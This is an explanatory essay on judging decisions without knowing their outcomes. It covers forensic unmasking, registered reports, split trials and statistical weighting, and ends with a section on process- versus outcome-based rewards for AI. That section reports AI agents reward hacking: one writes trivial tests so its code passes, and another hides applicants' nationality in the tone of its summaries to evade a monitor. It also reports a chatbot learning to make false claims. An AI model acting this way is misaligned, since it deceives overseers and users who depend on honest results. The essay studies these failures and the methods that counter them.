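Krane and colleagues' procedure lets analysts change their first interpretation as much as they like, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also has examiners analyze the trace first but restricts revisions. They suggested, for example, that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion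 of the original analysis, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

The laboratory could also make the rule for revising judgements depend on confidence. Examiners would mark each judgement as they made it, perhaps green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. They could then revise a tentative judgement fairly easily. Changing a confident one would require extra checks, such as a review by a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion, or the laboratory could forbid it altogether. If most of an examiner's first judgements are tentative, Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners should assess the trace independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

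### Deciding what to reveal, and in what order

Linear sequential unmasking suits comparisons of fingerprints, handwriting or bullets, but a pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has nothing to compare. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) therefore extended the method to expert judgement in general. They argued that people can reach different decisions from the same information if it arrives in a different order.

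The expanded version ranks information by its biasing power (how strongly it pushes the analyst towards a conclusion), its objectivity (how little room it leaves for interpretation) and its relevance to the task. Analysts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a forensic pathologist should therefore examine the body before considering any other information.

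Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet for laboratories, and rated common kinds of information on the basis of published experiments. High scores are bad on all three of their scales:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared in the usual way | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
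| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| News that the suspect has confessed | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The last two should never reach the analyst. The suspect's sample scores almost as badly for bias, but the analyst can't make a comparison without it, so it has to come late. The scores are judgements and vary with the case. A smudged crime scene print might score 5 for subjectivity, while a clear one might score 1 or 2.

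The kettle directors would find it hardest to score how irrelevant the sales figures are. That depends on whether they are judging the launch or the manager's reasoning.

### What examiners change after seeing the second print

Ulery and colleagues recorded what happens when examiners are free to revise. They gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each. Seventeen of the pairs matched, though the examiners didn't know how many did. Software first showed only the crime scene print. The examiner marked its minutiae, mostly points where a ridge ends or splits, and coloured each area by how clearly the ridges showed. After that, the software displayed the second print and logged every change the examiner made.

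Examiners declared a match 1,696 times and were wrong once. The table gives the changes as a share of the minutiae they had marked at first:

| | Minutiae added | Minutiae deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (1,695) | 21% | 8% |
| The false match (1) | 76% | 94% |
| Correct exclusions (427) | 5% | 3% |

In the false match, the examiner first marked 17 minutiae. After seeing the second print, the examiner deleted 16 of them, moved the remaining one and added 13. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none declared a match.

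The record showed something alarming about the one serious error. But changes alone are a poor sign of bias, because examiners also added or deleted minutiae in 90% of the correct matches. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most were reasonable. Often, seeing the second print had helped the examiner notice details that were present in the first but too faint to mark. Occasionally, an examiner marked a feature that nobody could have detected without the second print.

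These figures allow a rough test of the rules that Dror and colleagues suggested. A rule against deleting more than half of the original minutiae would have stopped the false match and easily allowed the average correct match. A ban on all deletions would also have stopped the false match, but it would have blocked the smaller corrections that examiners commonly made in correct matches. With only one false match, we can't tell which limit would better catch others. The examiner who made the false match also kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, so the error may reflect careless work more than the influence of the second print.

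The confidence rule works less well than one might expect. Examiners had coloured some areas as clear, meaning they were certain where every minutia was and where there were none. In 72% of the matches, they later changed minutiae in those areas. If every change to a confident judgement needed a second examiner, a laboratory would have to review nearly three-quarters of its matches.

The strictest rule would hold examiners to their first verdict on whether a print was good enough to identify anyone. In 389 comparisons of matching prints, examiners first judged that the crime scene print could only rule people out. In 103 of these, they changed their minds after seeing the second print and made a correct identification. In another 179 comparisons, the first verdict was the same but the prints did not match, and examiners made no false identifications. The strict rule would therefore have prevented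 103 correct identifications and no false ones in this sample. But most of the pairs in the study matched, so an examiner whom the second print simply biased towards declaring a match would usually have been right too.

### Acceptance in principle

Journals withhold something closer to an outcome, since referees don't see the study's findings at first. When a journal accepts the plan for a registered report in principle, it commits to publishing the final version, as Henderson and Chambers (2022) explain in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper for a second review.

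According to *Decisions, decisions*, the commitment holds only if the researchers did what they said they would, the study passed any quality checks specified in advance, and the data justify the conclusions. Journals differ over what to do when researchers depart from the plan, according to *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution*. Some might let the researchers request an amendment.

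The quality checks address flaws that only the results can reveal. Suppose a study tests whether a new teaching method improves reading scores, and nearly every pupil in both groups gets full marks. The test was too easy to detect a difference, so the null result doesn't show whether the method works. If the plan had said that average scores must fall below 90% for the comparison to count, the journal could reject the paper without considering whether the finding was welcome. Without that condition, the journal would have to publish, because the researchers had done what they agreed to do.

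BMC Psychology tried the same two stages on studies that were already complete. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) explains why. It cites a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent referees different versions of one manuscript. Referees rated the identical methods nearly twice as highly when the results were positive. Under the new procedure, referees would first see only the background and methods, and the journal would accept or reject the paper in principle. The same referees would then read the whole paper. They could reverse the acceptance only if the results and discussion departed unjustifiably from the stated aims and methods.

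This blinds the referees but not the authors, who already know their results when they describe the study's aims. An author whose main hypothesis failed could present a secondary one as the aim of the study, and the referees would then lock in their approval of a question chosen to fit the results. A registered report prevents this because referees review it before anyone knows the results. *BMC Psychology* referees also knew who the authors were, and a reader of the publisher's blog worried that they might guess the results from the authors' reputation.

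In an interview published by BioMed Central, the journal's publisher, the editor who handled the first paper said she felt as if she was reviewing half a paper, and had worried that good methods might lead to incomprehensible or badly analysed results. The paper's authors said the process might mean more work for editors and referees, and thought it could give false reassurance if nobody formally evaluated it.

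### The trial that seems not to have happened

BioMed Central announced that the journal would run the first randomised trial of results-free review. The first ten authors to volunteer would test the process, and later volunteers would be randomly assigned to results-free or ordinary review.

*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review vs Standard*, an early report by Button, Clark and colleagues, covers the first stage, which by then had a target of 20 papers. Of 50 research articles submitted since December 2016, 14 (28%) had entered the study. Six had received a first decision: two acceptances in principle, three requests for revision, and one rejection with an invitation to resubmit. Two had received a final decision, and one of these was an acceptance. First decisions took an average of 46 days, compared with 82 for the journal's ordinary submissions.

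Button and colleagues concluded that results-free review was feasible and might be slightly better than the journal's usual process. Three of the four researchers worked for the publisher. The study's six decisions are too few to support even a claim about speed, and without a comparison group it could not show whether the procedure reduced bias.

Comparing results-free papers with ordinary ones is especially hard because authors volunteer for the format. The first results-free paper came from researchers who told BioMed Central that they had chosen the format because their study did not support its hypotheses and they feared prejudice against null results. If many volunteers reason like this, results-free papers will contain more null results than ordinary papers even if referees treat both the same way. Randomly assigning volunteers to the two kinds of review would have solved that problem.

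BMC Psychology now describes the project as a closed pilot that ran from 2016 to 2020, and the journal no longer offers results-free review. Its account doesn't mention a randomised comparison, and no results from one seem to have appeared elsewhere. The journal could have ended the pilot for practical reasons, such as a shortage of volunteers, so the closure doesn't show that the procedure failed. Editors may also be less keen on two-stage review than researchers are. In a survey reported in *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias*, researchers ranked it second among the methods on offer, and editors ranked it fifth.

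### Splitting a trial

Some civil courts split a trial into two stages. The jury first decides whether the defendant is liable, and hears the full details of the claimant's injuries only if it has to set damages. Here the withheld information is an outcome. A lorry driver who glanced at his phone was equally careless whether the cyclist he hit broke a wrist or died, and a jury that doesn't know how badly the cyclist was hurt may find it easier to concentrate on what the driver did.

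The jury can't be completely blind, because nobody sues without claiming some harm. The harm is also sometimes evidence of fault. If the injuries show how fast the lorry was travelling, withholding them leaves the jury knowing less about what the driver did.

In a mock-jury study, Horowitz and Bordens (1990) found that juries in split trials were less likely to hold the defendant liable than juries in single trials. This fits the idea that evidence of suffering sways a jury's view of fault. It doesn't show that juries in split trials were more accurate, since they may also have missed evidence that properly counted against the defendant.

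The procedures differ most in what can undo the first verdict:

| Procedure | What the judge sees later | What can change the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential unmasking | Profiles of the victim and suspects | Anything, if the analyst documents it |
| Linear sequential unmasking | Suspect's sample | A limited set of changes, which may depend on the confidence first recorded |
| Registered report | Results of a study that had not begun | Departures from the plan, failed quality checks or unjustified conclusions |
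| Results-free review at *BMC Psychology* | Results of a finished study | Unjustified departures from the stated aims and methods |
| Split trial | Extent of the injuries | Nothing the jury hears in the second stage |

The kettle directors would do well to borrow from the registered report by listing, before the launch, what would reopen their verdict, such as learning that the manager had misreported her survey. Poor sales would not be on the list, though they might prompt someone to check the survey.

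### Who should take the second look?

A judge who has put a verdict on file may want to defend it. Tetlock thinks accountability works best when people feel no pressure to defend what they have already said, which counts against asking the same person to judge twice. All 170 fingerprint examiners revised some of their first analysis, so they don't seem to have been very attached to it, but moving a mark on a screen is easier than telling colleagues that you misjudged a manager.

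A fresh judge has no earlier verdict to defend, but she can be biased in other ways. If she knows the first verdict, she will tend to agree with it, a tendency Quigley-McBride and colleagues report among examiners who check each other's work. If she sees the outcome before forming her own view, she is open to the bias that the procedure is meant to prevent. It is safest for her to repeat both stages, recording her own blind verdict before she sees the outcome, but that doubles the work.

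Making even one careful record takes effort. When Ulery and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study that used some of the same prints, examiners found exclusions and inconclusive comparisons substantially harder if they had to mark their evidence. The requirement may also have changed their conclusions. Examiners sometimes identified someone from a matching print that they had first thought good enough only to rule people out. This happened with about a quarter of such prints in the new study and 1.8% in the earlier one, which required no marking. The studies differed in other ways, but asking people to record more may also lead them to find more.

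### Does staging lead to better verdicts?

When Krane and colleagues published their proposal, another biologist, Jeffrey Wells, replied that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody would know whether the remedy had worked. Krane and colleagues answered that expectations influence observers in every field where people have looked, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune. Brent Ostrum, another commentator, then reviewed the studies they had cited. Several had tested only students, and one, with 180 mental health experts, found no statistically significant bias. The two that tested qualified fingerprint examiners had five and six participants, and the misleading information had mostly pushed the examiners away from declaring a match.

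The evidence of bias has grown since then. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list experiments in which irrelevant information influenced practising experts in fields from bloodstain analysis to forensic pathology. Wells's other point still stands, because proof of a bias doesn't show that a particular remedy reduces it. The study by Ulery and colleagues can't settle whether the remedy works, because all the examiners saw the crime scene print first.

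Recent work leaves the same gap. *Biased and Biasing*, a 2025 review, recommends linear sequential unmasking and notes that the FBI put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants saw three possible matches for a criminal's face. They thought the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes looked more like the criminal, although the researchers had assigned the criminal records at random. That is a good reason to withhold the record until people have compared the faces, but the experiment did not test whether doing so helps.

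The best evidence for locking in a verdict comes from outside forensic science. In Brownback and Kuhn's die game, principals who set the fine before the roll based it more on what the agent had done. But the groups were small, and nobody could revise a fine afterwards, so the game doesn't test a second stage of review. Registered reports include both stages, and their lower rate of positive results suggests that acceptance in principle protects unwelcome findings, although researchers choose the format themselves, which may account for some of the difference.

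Staging is hard to test directly in forensics, partly because serious errors are rare. Ulery and colleagues saw one false match in 578 comparisons of prints that did not match. If that is the usual rate and staging halves it, a trial would need roughly 27,000 such comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers would need far fewer if they chose pairs that are unusually easy to confuse. They would then randomly assign examiners to see either the crime scene print first or both prints together. They would count missed matches as well as false ones, since a rule against revisions could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

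## How far should the outcome change the locked verdict?

The outcome of a single decision should usually change a careful judge's opinion only a little, because one result depends heavily on luck. After many decisions judged by the same criteria, the results can deserve more weight than the blind verdict, and they can show that the criteria are wrong. In either case, the locked verdict stays on file, and the judge revises only the current estimate of how good the decision was.

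### Sensitivity and noise

Bayes' rule has already shown how one success or failure should shift the odds that a decision was sound. Many organisations use scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and to combine two scores they need weights. Banker and Datar (1989), in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, worked out the weights for a principal who pays an agent according to several signals of effort that she can't observe. A signal should count for more if it is sensitive, meaning that it responds strongly to what the agent does, and for less if it is noisy. For two signals with independent errors:

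weight on signal 1 ÷ weight on signal 2 = (sensitivity 1 ÷ variance 1) ÷ (sensitivity 2 ÷ variance 2)

The variance is the average squared size of a signal's random error.

The same ratio applies when the directors only want to estimate how good a decision was. Suppose they score decisions on a scale where 0 is average and true quality has a variance of 1, so about two-thirds of decisions fall between −1 and 1. The blind score, b, equals the true quality plus a judging error with variance 1. The outcome, y, equals the true quality plus luck with variance 4. If everything follows a normal distribution and the errors are unrelated, the best estimate is

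estimated quality = (b + y/4) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/4) = 0.44b + 0.11y

The blind score gets four times the weight of the outcome because it has a quarter of the noise. Both scores are unreliable, so the weights add up to less than 1, which keeps the estimate closer to the average.

Suppose the manager's memo scores 1 and her launch scores −3. Before the directors see the sales figures, their best estimate is 0.50. Afterwards it is 0.11, which is still slightly better than average. That is a large fall, but a launch score of −3 or lower would follow such a memo only about 5% of the time. A launch score of −1 would lower the estimate only to 0.33.

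As in the earlier examples, giving the outcome too much weight can be worse than ignoring it. The average squared error is 0.50 with the blind score alone, 0.44 with the best weights, and at least 0.56 with equal weights.

Real measures can differ by much more than four to one. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared two imaginary hospitals that treat heart attacks. One uses none of the treatments that trials have shown to save lives, and 30% of its patients die. The other uses them 31% of the time, and 25% die. To detect the difference reliably, an auditor would need records for 27 patients from each hospital if counting treatments, but 1,350 from each, or three years of admissions, if counting deaths. If the second hospital's death rate were 29%, the auditor would need 73 years of admissions to detect the difference by counting deaths and four months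 by counting treatments.

Mant and Hicks acknowledge that the comparison favours process partly by design, because it covers only aspects of care whose effect on deaths researchers had already measured. Deaths also depend on things the audit leaves out, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. The death rate deserves more weight the more these things matter.

### What the rule assumes

Banker and Datar's rule is about one kind of effort, but a kettle manager has to divide her time between marketing, safety and other work, and the weights in her bonus affect how she divides it. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, found that when an agent has several tasks, a measure that becomes more sensitive to one of them shouldn't necessarily get more weight, even if it is perfectly aligned with what the firm wants.

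The rule also assumes that the agent can shift the results up or down but can't change the shape of their distribution. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, think this is too restrictive for executives, who can also choose how much risk to take or steer results past a target. In their model, the agent can produce any distribution he likes, at a cost. The best weights for his pay then depend only on how much the principal values each item, not on how noisy the item is. If the kettle firm's owners care about sales and not about memos, the best bonus for the manager would give no weight to a blind verdict.

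The evidence on executive pay is mixed. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun cite a 2003 study by Core, Guay and Verrecchia in which noisier measures had less weight in chief executives' cash pay, as the older rule predicts, but more weight in their total pay. The manager's situation is somewhere between the two models, since she can choose a safer or a riskier launch but can't make shoppers do whatever she wants. The challenge also applies only to pay, so the noise in the sales figures still matters if the directors want to know how good her decision was.

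A formula for weighting the items in an AI benchmark takes account of both value and noise. In Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, a designer publishes a weighted score and an AI laboratory decides how to improve its model in response. For a single item, the best weight is

w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply the laboratory can improve it, s is its noise, and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. With w, x and r all equal to 1, raising the noise from 1 to 4 cuts the weight from 0.50 to 0.20. With no noise, the weight equals the value.

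Someone also has to know how large the noise is. Haupt and colleagues could estimate it by comparing copies of a small language model whose training runs differed only in their random seed. A company can't repeat a launch with different luck, so the directors would have to estimate the noise from past launches, and their weights wouldn't be accurate to two decimal places.

Finally, the noise may change once people know how the evaluator will use a score. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) models a principal who approves agents if a noisy signal meets her standard. A more precise signal gives agents more reason to put resources into exceeding the standard, because doing so is more likely to win approval. Past a certain point, this response leaves the principal worse off than a less precise signal would. Similarly, a memo score that has been accurate for years could become less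 useful once managers learn that their bonuses depend on it.

### When many outcomes outweigh the judge

Now suppose the firm follows the same launch policy 16 times. If the luck in each launch is independent, averaging the results cuts the variance due to luck from 4 to 0.25. The judging error may not shrink at all. If the directors' checklist wrongly penalises any launch without a regional trial, it will penalise all 16, and the average blind score will be as wrong as a single one. In that case, the blind score and the average outcome should have equal weight after four launches, and after 16 the best weights are 0.17 for the blind score and 0.67 for the average outcome.

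If the policy has a blind score of 1 and an average outcome of −0.5, the directors should lower their estimate from 0.50, which is above average, to −0.17, which is slightly below.

The shift depends on the judges sharing their mistake. If 16 panels had judged the policy and made unrelated errors, averaging would have reduced those errors as much as it reduced luck. The weights would be 0.76 for the blind score and 0.19 for the outcome, so the blind score would still count four times as much as the outcome. The directors can't use agreement among the panels to tell whether the errors are shared, because people who apply the same faulty checklist will agree.

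Outcomes can reveal mistakes that evaluators miss because they all agree. The treatments in Mant and Hicks's audit were good criteria because randomised trials had already compared outcomes for patients with and without them. Mant and Hicks say it is inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it leads to better outcomes. An auditor can ignore whether individual patients died because researchers have already counted many deaths in trials.

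### Fourteen successes out of twenty

Blind judges are most likely to need this kind of correction on unconventional choices, which they may mistake for unsound ones. Suppose the directors give each of 20 launches without a regional trial a 30% chance of success. The firm goes ahead with all 20, and 14 succeed. If the forecast was right and the launches were independent, the chance of 14 or more successes was about one in 3,800.

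This differs from the probability that the forecast was right, which also depends on how plausible the alternatives are. Suppose the directors initially saw a 1% chance that such launches succeed 70% of the time, and a 99% chance that their 30% forecast was right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% rate by 7/3, and each failure divides them by the same amount. After 14 successes and six failures, the probability of the 70% rate rises from 1% to 90%. A single success would have raised it only to 2.3%.

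The directors can run this test only if they recorded a forecast along with their verdict. A verdict of "sound" or "unsound" is not enough, because a launch with a 30% chance of success can be sound if the possible gain is large. The firm also has to launch some proposals the directors rejected, because otherwise it will never discover which rejections were mistakes. It could launch a small random sample of those whose failure it could afford.

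Selection can also make a forecast miss this badly when nothing is wrong with the criteria. If the firm made 47 such launches and 27 of the failures were missing from its records, the directors would see 14 successes out of 20 although the true rate was 30%. Managers might also save their unusual launches for the easiest markets. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review, describes a similar problem called "cream skimming", in which hospitals admit healthier patients to improve their figures.

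Adjusting for such differences does not always remove the doubt. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* reviewed 36 studies comparing the quality of hospitals' care with death rates adjusted for how ill their patients were. Studies using the same approach reached conflicting conclusions. The kettle directors could reduce this doubt by listing which launches will count before any results arrive and checking whether their forecasts took the choice of market into account.

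Another possibility is that the same luck affected all 20 launches. Suppose that unusual launches succeed 70% of the time in one year out of five, when shoppers are eager for novelty, and 20% of the time in other years. The long-run average is 30%, as the directors said. But if all 20 launches are in the same year, the chance of 14 or more successes is 12%, not 0.03%. As *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) points out, the familiar idea that larger samples are more powerful assumes independent observations.

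The effect can be large in practice. *Assessment of paediatric inpatient care during a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, a study of Kenyan district hospitals, calculated the smallest improvement in malaria care it could detect with 25 cases from each hospital in each survey. That minimum rose from 9 to 20 percentage points as the similarity between cases within a hospital increased. In the example of the 16 launches, if the luck of any two launches had a correlation of 0.25, all 16 together would provide little more information than three independent launches. The weight on their average outcome would fall from 0.67 to 0.30, slightly below the 0.35 for the blind score.

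The harm may also come later. A kettle that sells well in its first year can have a faulty switch that leads to a recall in its third, and a regional trial might have exposed the fault. If eight of the 14 successes end that way, only six of the 20 launches really succeeded, which is exactly 30%. *Composite measures of quality of health care* cites slow outcomes, such as the return of a cancer, as a reason to measure process instead. Where serious harm takes years to appear, early results should count for less, and the directors should decide in advance how old a launch must be before it can count as a success.

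If none of these explanations fits, the directors should reread the locked verdicts to find what they had marked down in the 14 launches that worked. They can then change the criterion and test it on new launches, since a criterion chosen to fit 20 known results will fit those results well.

### One score or two?

The directors could merge the blind score and the outcome into a single number, or report the two side by side. Merging loses information that matters for learning. The manager's blind score of 1 and outcome of −3 give a merged score of 0.11, but so would a colleague's blind score of −0.5 and outcome of 3, and the two need different feedback. The manager reasoned well and did badly, so she should probably reason the same way next time and check whether her results hold any clue to what went wrong. Her colleague reasoned rather poorly and did well, so he needs to hear that his success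 may not last.

Praise for a decision should also follow the blind score, with the outcome shown beside it. The merged score is in theory a slightly better estimate of the decision's quality, with an average squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the blind score. But colleagues use praise to learn what to imitate, and they can imitate the manager's research more easily than her luck. If the outcome reveals something about her reasoning, the directors can explain that in a note.

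Pay is different because a bonus is a single amount, so somebody has to combine the scores to set it. If the firm doesn't fix the weights, each supervisor will choose their own. In a 2003 study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, a bank based bonuses on a balanced scorecard, which reports several kinds of performance separately. Supervisors could ignore measures, add others and change the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

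Supervisors can also give separate scores the wrong weight without meaning to. In an experiment by Lipe and Salterio (2000), also summarised by Management And Accounting Web, people evaluating two divisions of a company relied on the measures both divisions shared and gave less weight to those unique to one. Directors who weigh sales and memos informally may well give sales too much weight, because sales figures are easier to compare across managers than the strengths of a particular memo. A merged score with weights announced in advance is better for setting pay than separate scores. It also keeps some of the manager's reward dependent on results, which gives her less reason to write whatever memo the directors expect.

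Choosing those weights takes a value judgement as well as statistics. Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2012) show in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching* that people who combine measures of teaching must first decide what the score should predict. They can then derive the best weights from how reliable each measure is and how closely it tracks that goal. A merged score can predict well once the goal is settled. Education Week (2013) reported that, in a test using random assignment, a composite of pupils' feedback, classroom observations and growth in test scores closely predicted how much a high-performing group of teachers would raise test scores. Because the composite included growth in test scores, the result is weaker evidence of how well it would predict other things schools value.

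Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, would object to basing any pay on outcomes. They argue that outcomes correlate poorly with the quality of care, and that this does more harm when funders use outcomes to reward or punish hospitals than when a hospital uses them to improve itself. Their objection is strongest against paying for a single result. The directors could partly address it by basing the outcome share of the bonus on several launches, as long as those launches don't all depend on the same market.

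The directors need to keep the two scores separate across many decisions if they want to revise the judges' criteria. They can't use a merged score to test the criteria against results, because it already includes the results. Even if the blind scores were random numbers, the merged score would tend to be higher for launches that succeeded. A firm that pays bonuses on a merged score should therefore still keep both original scores.

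## What happens when an AI system is rewarded only for steps its overseer approves?

An AI system rewarded only for steps its overseer approves has less incentive to learn tricks that bring rewards later, but it also gets no reward for a good plan whose merit the overseer can't foresee. In experiments at Google DeepMind, this kind of training prevented several forms of cheating that ordinary training produced. But it doesn't stop a system from misleading the overseer within a single step. In a study of shopping advice, a chatbot learned to make false claims when it was trained on ratings given before anyone knew the consequences.

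### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to take actions that lead to higher rewards. Developers use this method to train language models, for example by rewarding a model when it solves a maths problem. Because training responds only to the reward, an agent can learn to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

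An outcome reward depends on the result, such as whether the answer is right, while a process reward depends on a judgement of the agent's steps or plan. The kettle company faces the same choice between paying its manager for her sales and paying her for her memo. But an agent may try thousands of variations during training, so it is more likely than a manager to find a weakness in the reward scheme.

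In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising process. In the short term, they said, it lets people use machine learning where they have no outcomes to train on, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, they expected it to help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game outcome measures. One response to Ought's post was that people have limited capacity for supervision and might do better to use it to specify the outcome well.

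Steven Byrnes objected that this kind of supervision limits what a system can achieve. An overseer can reward only the progress she recognises. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Byrnes discusses a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, who got it mainly from Paul Christiano. In this version, developers also isolate the AI while it thinks, and they don't expect the method to solve every safety problem.

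### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. It used grade school maths problems and measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of all problems that a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems where the model's written reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

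In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers gave the right number, 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

The table compares five versions of the same language model. Each wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The first two versions gave the most common answer among their solutions, and the other three used a second model, trained to check solutions, to choose one.

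| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Checker trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Checker trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
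| Imitated human solutions | Checker trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding a model for right answers produced nearly as many right answers as training it to imitate full human solutions, and it needed far less human input, but the reasoning was worse. The size of that difference is uncertain because human raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The reasoning error rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

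The last two rows are surprisingly close. The outcome-based checker was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet its verdicts matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that maths may be a special case, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

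The people who labelled the steps saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. They therefore knew the right answer and whether the model had reached it, which probably helped them to spot arithmetic errors. But raters used the same interface to measure trace errors, and every solution they rated for that purpose had reached the right answer. Outcome bias could have made them more forgiving of flawed steps, in which case the true trace error rates are higher than those in the table.

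In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved on to harder problems from the MATH benchmark and released 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that this approach beat outcome supervision, and claims that it also trains a model to produce reasoning people endorse. However, the 78% counts correct final answers, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning behind them was sound.

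In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that training on step rewards raised accuracy on the grade school problems but unexpectedly lowered it on MATH.

Human labels are also expensive, and much later work has replaced them with labels based on results. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes automated methods that use rollouts, in which a model repeatedly completes the solution from a given step. If most of the completions reach the right answer, the step gets a good label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an AI agent carries out tasks instead of solving maths problems, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Both kinds of label score individual steps, as process rewards do, but the scores depend on outcomes.

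Step rewards usually come from a model trained on such labels, and an agent can exploit that model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained directly on the reward model's scores may learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

### Cutting the link to later rewards

Process rewards leave another loophole even if the overseer judges every step well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with later rewards as well as its own, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes a later reward easier to get.

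Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to close this loophole. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because no later reward counts towards an earlier step. The overseer supplies the foresight instead, by judging how useful each step is likely to be. At step t, the two methods train the agent to maximise:

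ordinary training: rₜ + expected value of (γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less. The approval, a, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. She makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to, so it is an outcome-blind process verdict.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. Writing correct tests earns 0.1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, earning 1. Under ordinary training with γ = 1, writing thorough tests is worth 0.7 and writing trivial ones 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, without any further approval, each is worth 0.1, so the agent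 has no reason to prefer trivial tests. An overseer who expects thorough tests to be more useful can add approval for them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, under MONA, the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later rewards. It can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't cheat over several steps, since it might do so by accident or because of something it learned elsewhere.

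### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

The first environment was a real version of the testing example, in which the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

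In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected. Comparing income with expenses gave the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

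Ordinary training produced an agent that scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one case, a Welsh teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the agent described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing applicants' nationalities did not affect its performance.

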